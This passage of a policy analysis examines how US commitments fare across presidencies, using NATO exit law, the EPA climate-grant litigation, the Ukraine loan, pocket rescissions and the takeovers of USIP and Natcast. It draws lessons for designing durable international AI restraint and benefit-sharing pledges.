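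None of this required permission under Section 1250A, because moving soldiers does not legally suspend the treaty and the president commands the soldiers. One participant at the Brookings meeting reported that European governments worry less about formal exit than about the United States leaving key posts empty, blocking exercises and decisions, or obstructing a European response to a Russian attack. This kind of hollowing out most injures foreign governments and their citizens, who would struggle to get an American court to hear them.

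Congress had tried to limit troop cuts separately, through the defence act for fiscal 2026. The act stops the Pentagon from keeping fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days until Hegseth and the head of US European Command certify that the cut serves national security and that they have consulted allies. *In Senate-Passed NDAA, Shaheen-Led Provision Requires Trump Administration to Consult with Congress*, from Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office, sets out these terms. There were about 80,000 American troops in Europe, so the Pentagon could remove roughly 4,000 before the rule applied. Larger cuts lasting more than 45 days would require this certification but not a vote in Congress.

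The limit may also have been short-lived. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) notes that Congress attached it to funds for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. Press reports in November still described it as a constraint. The House's draft of the fiscal 2027 act would again set a minimum of 76,000 troops, and the Senate committee's draft would require an assessment 120 days before any reduction.

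By mid-November, allies expected a cut of only about 5,000 troops. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) attributes the change to higher European defence spending and the Pentagon's need for European bases in the war with Iran. It adds that the incoming Democratic Congress would make large cuts harder. Diplomats said at the time that the decision would probably slip into 2027. American self-interest seems to have done at least as much as any statute to keep the troops in Europe.

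The proposed NATO Shield Act would tighten the rules on formal exit. Representatives Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced it on 24 September 2026. It would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and to report the legal and strategic reasons. Any withdrawal would stop after 30 days unless Congress approved it, long before the treaty's one-year notice period ended. The bill also provides for faster votes and court review, and it treats leaving NATO as a matter of war powers, where Congress has stronger constitutional authority. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. As described so far, the bill does little to prevent hollowing out.

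Section 1250A therefore affects the possible ways out of NATO very unevenly.

| | Exit with approval | Exit in defiance of the law | Hollowing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president with both chambers, or with two-thirds of the senators present | The president | The president and the defence secretary |
| By what act | A vote, then written notice | Written notice | Orders about troops, posts and exercises |
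| How fast | A year from the notice | A year, unless a court intervenes | Days to months |
| Main cost | Public votes by members of Congress | A lawsuit and a fight with Congress | Allies' trust and access to their bases |
| Who might sue | 34 senators, on an untested theory | A chamber of Congress, or people and firms with NATO jobs or contracts | Almost nobody |

### Binding later voters

Voters in 2028 might elect a president who promised to leave NATO or end an AI pledge. It seems undemocratic for a law passed by an earlier Congress to stop that president from doing what the voters asked.

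Under the law, the president can still take the country out of NATO, but only with Congress's agreement. The voters who choose the president in 2028 will also elect members of Congress, and Congress can repeal the law by a simple majority if the president signs the repeal. Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so a narrow majority could still be blocked. However, that applies to repealing almost any law, and a majority of senators can change the rule.

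Letting a president withdraw without Congress can also bind later voters. If the United States left NATO, it could rejoin only if every remaining member agreed. If it broke a promise to a country that had closed its frontier AI programme, that country would be unlikely to close the programme a second time. If a president let companies release a model that the pledge had kept them from releasing, no later majority could recall the copies.

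A statutory bar offers the partner only limited protection, because later majorities can repeal it. In the invented bargain where the partner needs at least a 55% chance that the promise is kept, suppose that a bar stops half of the presidents who want to leave, because Congress refuses to approve it. The chance of keeping the promise rises from 80% to 90% at each change of president, and from 51% to 73% over three changes. If half of the blocked presidents undermine the pledge without formally leaving it, the figures fall to 85% and 61%, which is still enough for the partner to take the deal, but only narrowly.

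Half may be optimistic. Every new president since 1993 has begun with their own party in control of both chambers, so the protection depends on members willing to defy a president they have just campaigned with. NATO has had enough such members. Republicans controlled Congress throughout 2025 and 2026 and did not repeal Section 1250A. An AI pledge would not have comparable support, at least at first, and the law protecting it would be much easier to repeal than the one protecting a 77-year-old alliance.

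A *sunset clause*, which makes a law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it, would go further to meet the democratic objection. But it would also let the pledge's protection lapse if a divided Congress did nothing, whereas a law without a sunset would stay in force. Even 41 senators may be able to block a renewal. The troop limit for Europe has this problem if it did expire with one year's funds. A sunset in an AI law should at least fall after the promised period, since a partner can't rely on a two-year law to plan ten years ahead.

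A *suspension clause* would let the president pause a commitment briefly in an emergency. One participant at the Brookings meeting suggested adding such a clause to the NATO law, which currently treats suspension and permanent exit alike. The clause would weaken the argument that presidents must be free to leave at once when something goes badly wrong. But it would also give a determined administration a loophole, so it would need to keep the pause short and bar the president from repeating it for the same reason.

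### A statutory bar for AI restraint

Congress has already legislated on one restraint pledge, but only as a statement of policy. The defence act for fiscal 2025 declares it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision does not forbid any particular system, withhold money or give anyone a right to sue. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a stronger measure in 2023, a ban on using federal funds for AI that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass their bill.

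The fiscal 2027 defence act was the next opportunity. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress still had to negotiate and pass it in mid-November, so any limits on AI in the drafts were not yet law. If the final act contains no such limits, the new Democratic majorities can try to add one to the following year's act.

They could not simply copy Section 1250A with "AI agreement" in place of "North Atlantic Treaty". Leaving NATO requires one visible act, a written notice that the other members will receive. Abandoning a restraint pledge may require no act that anybody outside a data centre can see. A company trains a larger model on the same chips it used for the last one, or an agency stops asking for test results. The United States could remain a party to the agreement the whole time. An AI law therefore has to forbid the conduct itself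 and force officials to report on it. It might contain these elements:

1. *Conduct.* No federal agency may train, buy or deploy a system above a stated limit, and no company may train one in the United States, unless the system has passed the tests agreed with the partner.
2. *Approval.* Only an act of Congress can raise the limit or exempt a system from it.
3. *Certificates.* Every 90 days, named officials and each large developer certify to both chambers and to the partner that they have complied. A developer that misses a certificate loses permission to train until it supplies one.
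4. *Money.* No federal funds from any act, in any year, may support the forbidden work.
5. *Emergencies.* The president may suspend the limit for 60 days after giving Congress written reasons, for example that a rival has secretly built such a system. The suspension then ends unless Congress extends it, and the president may not repeat it on the same facts.
6. *Lawsuits.* Either chamber may sue over a breach. So may a developer that has obeyed the limit and lost business to one that has not.
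7. *Expiry.* The law lasts at least as long as the promise to the partner.

The certificates matter most because each is due on a known date, so a missing one is evidence that officials have stopped complying. Officials could lie in a certificate, but they would risk prosecution, and staff who knew the truth could report it. The lawsuits clause relies on a concrete injury that courts already recognise, a company's own loss of sales to a competitor. The clauses on companies also rest on Congress's power over commerce, so a president could not challenge them merely by claiming an exclusive power over treaties.

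Military systems are harder to cover. A president could claim that the commander in chief decides which weapons the armed forces use, and could keep the evidence classified. But Congress controls which weapons it pays for, so the ban on funds is probably its best tool. The ban would also be a natural way to write Trump and Xi's reported promise to keep humans involved in military decisions into law.

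An administration could also decline to enforce the law against companies. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and Apple and Google put the app back in their stores after the attorney general assured them they would face no penalties. The law stayed on the books but failed to achieve its purpose for about a year.

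A developer that accepted a similar assurance would still be taking a risk. The government generally has five years to seek penalties, so a company that trained a forbidden model in 2030 could face a case under a different president in 2033. Congress could set a longer period. It could also let courts impose penalties in suits that competitors bring, which would leave less to the attorney general's discretion. Neither measure would protect the partner from a president and Congress who agreed to repeal the law.

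## Grant money held at a bank: the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund

A benefit-sharing pledge usually needs money every year, and a president can withhold that money even if a law keeps the country formally in the agreement. Supporters can try to prevent this by moving the money out of the Treasury before a new president takes office. Joe Biden's administration did so in 2024 with $20 billion for clean energy lending. Donald Trump's administration froze the money four weeks after his inauguration, and almost 22 months later most of the recipients still can't spend it.

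### How the money reached Citibank

Congress created the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund in Section 60103 of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which passed without any Republican votes. The section gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $27 billion for grants to cut emissions and finance low-carbon technology. The EPA had until 30 September 2024 to *obligate* the money, which means legally committing the government to pay it. The government *disburses* money when it pays it out.

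The EPA set aside $7 billion for its Solar for All programme. In August 2024 it awarded the other $20 billion to eight nonprofits, including $6.97 billion to Climate United Fund and $5 billion to the Coalition for Green Capital, according to JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds*. The nonprofits were to lend and invest the money, partly through smaller lenders and state "green banks".

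With an ordinary federal grant, the recipient asks the agency for money as costs arise, so a new administration can stop approving the payments. The EPA instead moved the awards into accounts for the grantees at Citibank. Each grantee could draw on its account, but under an agreement with the bank, the EPA could take control of the account by sending a "notice of exclusive control". Citibank also served as the government's *financial agent*, a bank that the Treasury appoints to handle federal business.

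### The freeze and the lawsuits

Citibank stopped paying the grantees in mid-February 2025, before the EPA had terminated any grants and without a court order freezing the money. Citibank later argued that it had lawfully followed the federal government's instructions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank*.

Climate United sued the bank and the EPA on 8 March. Three days later, the day before a hearing, the EPA sent all eight grantees termination notices. It alleged problems with fraud, waste and the award process, and "misalignment with the Agency's priorities", as Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* recounts. Other grantees also sued, and the court combined the cases.

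On 15 April, Judge Tanya Chutkan issued a preliminary injunction that barred the EPA from carrying out the terminations and required Citibank to resume payments while the case continued. Before she ruled, the EPA had warned that the groups could spend $625 million immediately and that it was unlikely to get the money back, according to E&E News' *EPA asks judge to block $625M in climate grants*. On 16 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended the order to pay, but the EPA still could not take the money back.

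The Coalition for Green Capital had withdrawn some of its money before the suspension, but the appeals court had also told everyone involved to take no action on the disputed funds. The court confirmed only in October 2026 that the suspension did not cover the withdrawn money, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.*

In September 2025 an appeals panel voted two to one to throw out the injunction. Judge Neomi Rao wrote for the majority that most of the claims belonged in another court. She also thought that making the grants had satisfied any duty the EPA had to spend the money, and that the agency could cancel them afterwards as part of managing public funds. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, objecting that her colleagues had treated the case as an ordinary contract dispute and ignored what the government had done. The full court set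 aside the panel's decision in December and reheard the case in February 2026.

On 4 August 2026 the full court upheld Chutkan's entire injunction in a short judgment without an opinion. The court planned to let payments resume a week later, but the grantees agreed to leave the money frozen while the government appealed. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) note in *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket* that the deal kept the case off the Supreme Court's docket for quick decisions, where the grantees might have lost.

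On 2 November 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to take the case (petition No. 26-589), and Citibank filed its own petition the same day. By 3 December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case (Johansson 2026, *EPA climate grants*). About $16 billion is at stake. Bob Wagman, head of the association of lawyers who practise in the Court of Federal Claims, said he would hate to see support only for programmes with a "four-year life" (Phillis 2026, *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*).

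The 656 days from 15 February 2025 to 3 December 2026 equal 45% of a four-year presidential term of 1,461 days. Guillén and Chemnick expect the freeze to last until summer 2027 if the Supreme Court takes the case. By 30 June 2027 it would have lasted 865 days, or 59% of the term. The government has not won a final ruling that the terminations were lawful, but it has kept nearly all of the disputed money out of use while the case continues.

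### Which court can hear the case

Unlike the people who might sue over an exit from NATO, the grantees had no trouble establishing standing, because they had lost access to their own accounts. They did have difficulty finding the right court to sue in.

Nobody can sue the federal government unless Congress has consented. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people ask a federal district court to overturn an agency's unlawful decision. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims for money to the Court of Federal Claims, which can make the government pay compensation but generally can't order an agency to restore a grant.

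Courts decide which law applies by looking at the source of the plaintiff's right and the remedy the plaintiff wants. The Justice Department (2025) argued that the case belonged in the claims court because the grantees' rights came from their grant agreements and they wanted a contractual remedy. The grantees replied that their rights came from Section 60103, which required the EPA to fund the programme, and that they wanted the EPA to stop interfering with money already in their accounts. Chutkan agreed with them, and described part of the remedy as the recovery of "specific money". The Citibank accounts did help in court, because a grantee still waiting for its first payment from the Treasury would have found that argument harder to make.

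The Supreme Court may disagree with her. In two preliminary rulings in 2025, on teacher-training and medical research grants, it indicated that challenges to grant terminations probably belong in the claims court. On 16 November 2026 it declined to review *Trump v. Thakur*, leaving in place an order that protects some researchers' grants on free speech grounds. But the lower court in that case had sent grantees who had no free speech claim to the claims court, as Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains. The climate grantees have not made a free speech claim, so they have to persuade the justices that breaking a spending law is different from breaking a contract.

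The government has a reasonable argument for having the claims court hear these disputes. If a district judge orders payment and an appeals court later reverses the order, the money may already be gone, whereas the government can still compensate the grantees if it withholds payment and later loses.

Compensation would do little for the programme, though. The EPA could empty the accounts, and the grantees might have to close years before a judge awarded them anything. They might also get nothing, because the Justice Department said it would argue in the claims court that the EPA had not breached the agreements. A nonprofit that planned to lend most of its grant to others might struggle to prove that it had lost the whole amount itself. Most of the households and businesses waiting for loans would have no contract with the EPA to sue on.

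A large damages award might not deter an administration either. According to The Daily Climate's *Trump’s EPA risks billions in legal claims as it targets climate grants*, agency lawyers warned that blocking the grants could expose the government to billions of dollars in damages, but Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, went ahead. If only the claims court can hear such cases, an administration can choose to cancel a programme and have taxpayers pay any damages, perhaps under a different president.

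Members of Congress (2026) also argued in a brief to the D.C. Circuit that the claims court could not protect Congress's power over spending. After the EPA cancelled their Solar for All grants, several states tried to avoid choosing between the courts by suing for compensation in the claims court and for an order against the EPA in a district court. Prang reported in *States Sue Trump’s EPA Over ‘Solar for All’ Grant Cuts* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called these "different buckets of relief".

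### How Congress's repeal split the judges

In July 2025 the Republican Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending law. It repealed Section 60103 and cancelled the "unobligated balances", meaning money the EPA had not yet legally committed. The grantees pointed out that all their money was obligated, so the cancellation did not apply to it.

But Congress had now repealed the law that the grantees accused the EPA of violating, and the government argued that the EPA could not violate a law that no longer existed. The grantees answered that Congress had deliberately left the obligated money alone and had not made the earlier terminations lawful. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of the Senate's environment committee, had said the bill was meant to cancel the frozen billions, according to the Associated Press' *EPA says Trump’s big bill should help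 in its fight*. Her account helps the government, but the enacted text cancels only unobligated money.

The judges divided over the effect of the repeal, as the D.C. Circuit's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* (2026) sets out.

| Judges | Likely effect of the repeal | Block the 2025 terminations? | Let the grantees spend now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillard, Wilkins, Childs, Pan, Garcia | None on money already obligated and disbursed | Yes | Yes |
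| Millett | The EPA need not spend other funds on running the grants | Yes | No, hold the money at Citibank for now |
| Srinivasan | The EPA could now end the grants without breaking Section 60103 | No, but yes if Congress had not repealed it | No |
| Katsas, Rao, Walker | The EPA could now end the grants without breaking Section 60103 | No | No |

The judges voted six to four to uphold the block on the terminations. They split five to five on the rest of the injunction, including the order to pay, and a tie leaves the lower court's decision in place. They also split evenly on whether Section 60103 still limits future terminations. If it doesn't, the EPA could try to end the grants again, and the grantees might have only a contract claim for compensation.

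Without the repeal, seven of the ten judges would have blocked the terminations. The grantees' position was therefore fairly strong against a president acting alone, but much weaker once Congress had joined in. Congress could also have cancelled the obligated balances, and the grantees would then have had to argue that it had unconstitutionally taken their property. Obligating the money in time did protect it from Congress's cancellation of unobligated money, which didn't require the government to terminate any grants.

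### The government's complaints about the programme

Zeldin accused the Biden administration of "self-dealing and conflicts of interest", unqualified recipients and weak oversight (Musto, *Appeals court allows Trump administration to end the ‘climate bank’*). West Virginia and 23 other Republican-led states said that the EPA had "a duty" to cancel the grants (Clark, 2026, *Red states back EPA freeze of $20B in climate grants*). The EPA also complained that the Biden administration had improperly routed the grants through Citibank. This complaint is awkward for anyone planning a similar fund, because making money hard for a hostile administration to reach also makes it hard for an honest one to supervise.

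When Chutkan asked for evidence of fraud, the EPA provided none and turned to more general concerns about oversight. The two judges in the panel's majority gave those concerns more weight, writing that the government had to ensure proper management of a multibillion-dollar fund. Six judges of the full court later said the EPA had acted "based solely on a policy disagreement". But these were preliminary rulings, and no court has made a final decision on how well the Biden administration chose or supervised the grantees.

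Zeldin also accused his predecessors of rushing money out before they lost power. He often compared the grants to "gold bars" thrown off the Titanic, an image he took from an EPA official whom activists had secretly filmed in December 2024. The timing of the awards doesn't fit this accusation very well, because the EPA made them in August 2024, before the election, and Congress had set the September deadline two years earlier.

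The EPA amended the grant agreements in December 2024, after Trump won the election. The Justice Department says the amendments changed the termination clause, which the grantees dispute. Even if the amendments were proper, they gave the government an argument it would not have had if the EPA had settled the final terms before the election.

### Who should control an AI benefit fund

Suppose Congress created a fund in 2027 to pay for computing power in countries that had given up their own frontier AI programmes. In the invented bargain at the start, early payment raised what the partner country had left after a breach from 40 to 80. But the partner couldn't buy chips with money in a frozen account, so early payment might not help it for years, including when it had to decide whether to restart its own programme.

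The account holder should therefore owe its duties to the recipients, not to the US government. A written agreement could require it to pay on fixed dates and to keep paying if a US agency asked it to stop, unless a court ordered it to stop. Citibank, by contrast, was the government's agent, and a contract gave the EPA a way to take control of the accounts.

The fund would still need protection against fraud. An independent auditor could suspend a payment for, say, 60 days if it gave both sides written evidence. An arbitrator both sides had accepted in advance could then decide whether to extend the suspension. This would answer part of the oversight complaint without letting a new administration freeze every account because it disliked the policy.

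Congress could help by stating in the law that deposited money belongs to the recipients and that a later repeal doesn't affect it. It could also authorise district courts to order payment, which would avoid much of the Tucker Act dispute. A later Congress could change these rules, but only openly, and it might owe the recipients compensation for taking their property.

Recipients would also need enough money from other sources to survive a long lawsuit. The panel that ruled against the climate grantees gave little weight to the risk that some would have to suspend operations, because those grantees existed only to apply for and spend these grants. An organisation with other income could keep its staff and pay its lawyers during a two-year freeze.

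Even a well-drafted agreement might not fully protect an account at an American bank. Federal officials regulate the bank and give it business, so it has reasons to cooperate with them even when its contract doesn't require it. Holding the money outside the United States would reduce the pressure to cooperate. The recipients should also start spending early, because a new administration can freeze a bank balance much more easily than it can recover money a partner has already spent on computers in its own country.

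## Money paid out early to outside funds and endowments

On 10 December 2024, 41 days before Donald Trump returned to office, the US Treasury moved $20 billion for Ukraine into a fund run by the World Bank. Trump had campaigned against Joe Biden's spending on the war. In his first two months as president he froze foreign aid and briefly stopped arms deliveries to Kyiv, but there is no public sign that he tried to get the $20 billion back. Other American funding pledges did much worse, including two that relied on organisations meant to operate independently of the White House.

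### How the Ukraine loan worked

The $20 billion was the American share of a $50 billion loan to Ukraine that the G7 countries and the European Union agreed to in 2024. Western governments had frozen the Russian central bank's reserves after the 2022 invasion. Clearing houses in the EU hold most of these reserves and earn large profits by investing the cash. White & Case's *ERA Loans for Ukraine Initiatives* (2024) describes how these profits repay the loan. They go into a mechanism run by the European Commission, which gives Ukraine grants to repay the lenders. Any reparations Russia pays could also go toward the loan.

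EU officials expected profits of roughly €2.5 billion to €3 billion a year. At that rate, the lenders would need 15 to 18 years to recover €45 billion (about $50 billion), even without interest. If a peace deal released the reserves early and Russia paid no reparations, the United States could lose much of its money.

The foreign aid agency USAID took on that risk by guaranteeing the loan. For a loan guarantee, Congress has to appropriate only what officials expect it to cost over the life of the loan. A White House budget record, in OpenOMB's *Sovereign Credit Direct Loan Financing Account*, lists $20 billion of borrowing authority and a guarantee subsidy of about $535 million, less than 3 cents on the dollar. USAID backed the loan with Ukraine aid that Congress had passed in April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Direct Financial Support for Ukraine* (2025).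 Biden's officials therefore didn't need another vote.

The administration originally planned to spend half of the $20 billion on arms. Roll Call's *G7 agrees to use interest on Russian assets for Ukraine loan* (2024) reported that this would have required Congress to change the rules on military aid by mid-December. The White House had said from the start that it would otherwise provide the full amount as economic aid, and it did. The World Bank can't pay for weapons, so by sending the money through it, the administration gave up the arms spending in order to pay on time.

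The last steps took 11 days. The fund's governing committee approved its rules on 2 December. On 9 December the head of USAID, Samantha Power, signed the guarantee (Salina Post, 2024), and the United States and Ukraine concluded the loan agreement. The Treasury transferred the full $20 billion the next day. Officials hoped that paying before the inauguration would protect the money, according to Business Recorder's *US Treasury disburses $20 billion in Ukraine loan funds* (2024). On 13 December the committee approved a $15 billion grant to keep Ukraine's public services running and a $1 billion grant for economic reforms (World Bank, *F.O.R.T.I.S. Ukraine Financial Intermediary Fund*).

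By the inauguration, the committee had allocated 80% of the money. The other $4 billion still needed the committee's approval, and a hostile government with a vote there could have delayed it. The committee met again in May 2025, and the fund published an activity report dated 1 July 2025, the day USAID ceased to exist as a separate agency. The fund could continue without USAID because it already had the cash.

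Trump doesn't seem to have tested the World Bank's protection, so it is hard to tell how much it mattered. The Bank's founding agreement protects its property from seizure "by executive or legislative action", and that protection has the force of law in the United States. The climate grantees' accounts at Citibank had no comparable protection. But Trump also had little to gain from seizing the money. Russian profits were supposed to repay the loan, so doing so would have saved taxpayers little, and it would have alarmed every other government that sends money through the Bank. An AI benefits fund that American taxpayers had paid for would be more tempting to seize.

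### Yearly payments to the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund pays for climate projects in developing countries. Barack Obama pledged $3 billion to it in 2014 and paid $1 billion, half of that three days before he left office. Trump paid nothing in his first term. Biden paid another $1 billion in 2023 and pledged a further $3 billion that December. In early 2025 Trump's administration notified the United Nations it was cancelling everything still unpaid.

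| Pledge | Promised | Paid | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2014 | $3 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Biden, 2023 | $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
| Total | $6 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |

The fund received a third of what two presidents had promised it. It couldn't sue for the rest, because the pledges were only political commitments. The cancellation did Trump little political harm at home, where his supporters approved of it. In January 2026 the Treasury also withdrew the United States from the fund and gave up its seat on the board.

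Trump cancelled only the Green Climate Fund money that his predecessors had not yet sent. He didn't recover the $500 million that Obama paid in his last week in office, although Republicans had objected to it. An outgoing president who wants a promise to survive can therefore do more with one early payment than with a larger pledge for later years.

### Impoundment and the pocket rescission

Once Congress appropriates money, the president has a legal duty to spend it, which might reassure a foreign partner. But presidents have sometimes refused to spend the money or delayed spending it, which lawyers call *impoundment*. Richard Nixon did this so often that Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974.

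Under the act, a president who wants to cancel an appropriation sends Congress a request called a special message. The administration may then withhold the money for up to 45 days of continuous congressional session. If Congress does nothing in that time, the administration must release the money. Congress can approve the request by simple majorities because the act rules out a Senate filibuster. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) reports that Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion in 2025.

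Most appropriations also have an expiry date, often 30 September, the end of the government's fiscal year. If the president sends the request with fewer than 45 days left, the administration can withhold the money until it expires, a manoeuvre called a *pocket rescission*. Congress then has to act to save the spending, whereas normally it has to act to cancel it.

On 28 August 2025, 33 days before the end of the fiscal year, Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion of foreign aid. It was the first pocket rescission since 1977, according to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*. Aid organisations had already sued over the broader freeze he ordered on his first day in office. Two weeks before the proposal, a divided appeals panel in Washington ruled that they had no right to sue over the withheld funds. According to TRT World's *US appeals court allows Trump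 to cut billions in foreign aid*, Judge Karen Henderson wrote in the decision that only the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could do so.

The panel then amended its opinion, which allowed the organisations to pursue a different legal claim. On 3 September, District Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to obligate about $10.5 billion before it expired. The government said it would spend $6.5 billion of this anyway, so the dispute was over the remaining $4 billion, which was part of the pocket rescission.

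The Supreme Court suspended Ali's order for that $4 billion on 26 September, four days before the money was due to expire. The Court gave two main reasons in its short order, *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025): the government had made a good enough case, at that early stage, that the Impoundment Control Act barred the lawsuit, and the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the aid organisations. The justices added that this was not a final ruling on the merits. In dissent, Elena Kagan objected that the Court was deciding a major question before any appeals court had ruled on it (Howe 2025, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to withhold billions in foreign-aid funding*).

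Trump again moved to cancel funding on 25 September 2026, this time $810 million for refugee services, education, housing and other programmes. The money was due to expire in five days, and the House had already left Washington until after the midterm elections. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded on 29 September that the president may not withhold money past its expiry date. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, dismissed GAO as "hyper partisan", according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026).

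GAO can sue under the act, but it has done so only once, in 1975, and dropped the case after the administration released the money. The Supreme Court has not decided whether pocket rescissions are legal. Senators Patty Murray and Jeff Merkley tried to pass a bill to cancel the latest one and ban rescission requests within 90 days of the money's expiry. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that Ron Johnson, a Republican senator, blocked it.

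Democrats will have more leverage when they take over Congress in January 2027. In *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), the law firm Akin expects Murray and Representative Rosa DeLauro, who are in line to chair the two appropriations committees, to insist on limits in the next spending bills. Current funding runs out on 11 December 2026. In early December, negotiators were working on a stopgap until late March, which would leave the full-year bills to the new majorities, though Trump could still veto those bills.

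A benefit-sharing pledge that relies on yearly appropriations is very vulnerable to this tactic. A foreign government would probably have even more trouble suing than an American aid group had, and the justices have already given weight to the president's role in foreign affairs. Congress could reduce the risk by appropriating the money with no expiry date. A president could still withhold it, but could not wait for it to lapse. Congress could also set a payment date and give the recipient an explicit right to sue.

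### The US Institute of Peace and Natcast

Another way to protect the money is to give it to an organisation with its own board. Congress created the US Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation to study and help prevent violent conflict. Most of its money came from yearly appropriations, recently about $55 million. The president appointed most of the board with the Senate's consent. He could remove members only for reasons such as a felony conviction or persistent neglect of duty, or on the recommendation of the board or of certain congressional committees.

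On 14 March 2025, Trump dismissed the appointed board members without relying on any of those grounds. That left three members who sat on the board because of their government jobs, including Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth. They replaced the institute's president, and three days later the new leaders' team entered the headquarters with help from the Washington police. By the end of the month, the team had dismissed nearly all the staff and moved to transfer the building, worth about $500 million, to the federal agency that manages government property.

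The institute's former leaders had standing to sue, and in May Judge Beryl Howell of the district court declared the takeover unlawful. They returned to the building. In June an appeals panel suspended her ruling, reasoning that the institute probably exercised executive power and that Trump could therefore dismiss its board. The administration then retook control and dismissed the staff again.

The Supreme Court has since weakened this kind of protection. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, it struck down the limits on removing members of the Federal Trade Commission. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him" (quoted in CBS News, *How the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's agenda*, 2026). The institute's old board could still argue that peace research and mediation are not exercises of presidential power, but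 the appeals panel doubted that argument even before *Slaughter*.

Congress may have more success protecting an organisation's director than its board. A 2021 law requires an advisory board to approve the removal of the director of Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster. Trump dismissed six of the board's seven members in 2025 and nobody replaced them, so the board could not give its approval when officials then tried to remove the director, Michael Abramowitz. On 10 November 2026 an appeals court upheld an order keeping him in his job. According to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026), the judges thought the law compatible with *Slaughter* because the president can still remove the board members, who can in turn remove the director.

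But Abramowitz won his job at a broadcaster that the administration had already hollowed out. It had put him and about 1,300 colleagues on indefinite leave, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*. Protecting the head of an AI fund would likewise achieve little if officials could still withhold the fund's money or send its staff home.

Natcast was formally more independent of the president. It was a private nonprofit, set up during the Biden administration to run a national semiconductor research centre that Congress called for in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The president did not appoint its board. Days before Trump's inauguration, the Commerce Department signed a long-term agreement to give it up to $6.3 billion.

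In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his department would reclaim up to $7.4 billion intended for Natcast. He argued that the agreement was invalid because the Biden administration had created Natcast unlawfully. Federal law forbids agencies to set up corporations to do their work without specific authorisation from Congress. Congress had ordered the Commerce Department to establish the research centre but had not authorised Natcast by name. Natcast disputed Lutnick's account but soon laid off most of its employees.

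Trump didn't need to control Natcast's board because the Commerce Department controlled Natcast's money. Biden's officials had hurried to finish both the Natcast agreement and the Ukraine payment before the inauguration, but the payment gave much more protection. The Treasury had transferred the full $20 billion for Ukraine, while Natcast relied on Commerce to keep paying for years. When Lutnick acted seven months into the term, he mainly risked a lawsuit from an organisation that was running out of money to pay its lawyers.

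A fund for AI benefits could avoid these problems if Congress authorised it by name and paid in the whole endowment at the start. Its trustees should choose their own successors, and the president should have no power to appoint or dismiss them. The fund should only hold and pay out money. It should leave decisions such as who may buy advanced chips to the government, because a body that regulates or conducts diplomacy is easier to portray as part of the executive branch. Private donors could add money later, but the fund should not depend on them to replace a missing federal payment.

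This fund would still be vulnerable. The Justice Department could investigate it for fraud, and a later Congress could tax it or try to change its charter. But those attacks would take longer than withholding next year's payment.

### A 12-year pledge as an illustration

Suppose the United States promises a partner $1 billion a year for 12 years, with presidential elections after the fourth and eighth years. Assume, for illustration, a 50% chance at each election that the winner stops the payments for good.

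The partner receives $4 billion before the first election. It has a 50% chance of receiving the next $4 billion, worth $2 billion on average, and a 25% chance of receiving the last $4 billion, worth $1 billion on average. Its expected total is $7 billion, or 58% of the $12 billion promised.

| What happens | Chance | Total received |
|---|---|---|
| The first new president stops the payments | 50% | $4 billion |
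| The second new president stops them | 25% | $8 billion |
| Neither stops them | 25% | $12 billion |

The usual result is much worse than the average. Half the time, the partner gets only a third of the money. Washington could raise the average to $12 billion by promising about $1.7 billion a year, but the partner would still have an even chance of getting less than $7 billion. A partner that has closed its own frontier AI programme can't rely on the average, because it will get only one of the possible outcomes.

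If the United States instead pays the full $12 billion into a secure outside fund at the start, neither election affects the money. If the fund earns 3% a year, about $10.3 billion is enough to pay out $1 billion at the beginning of each of the 12 years. Congress would still have to find the whole sum in one budget, which is politically much harder than finding $1 billion. The Ukraine loan avoided this difficulty because officials expected Russian assets to repay nearly all of it, but few AI pledges will have a similar source of repayment.

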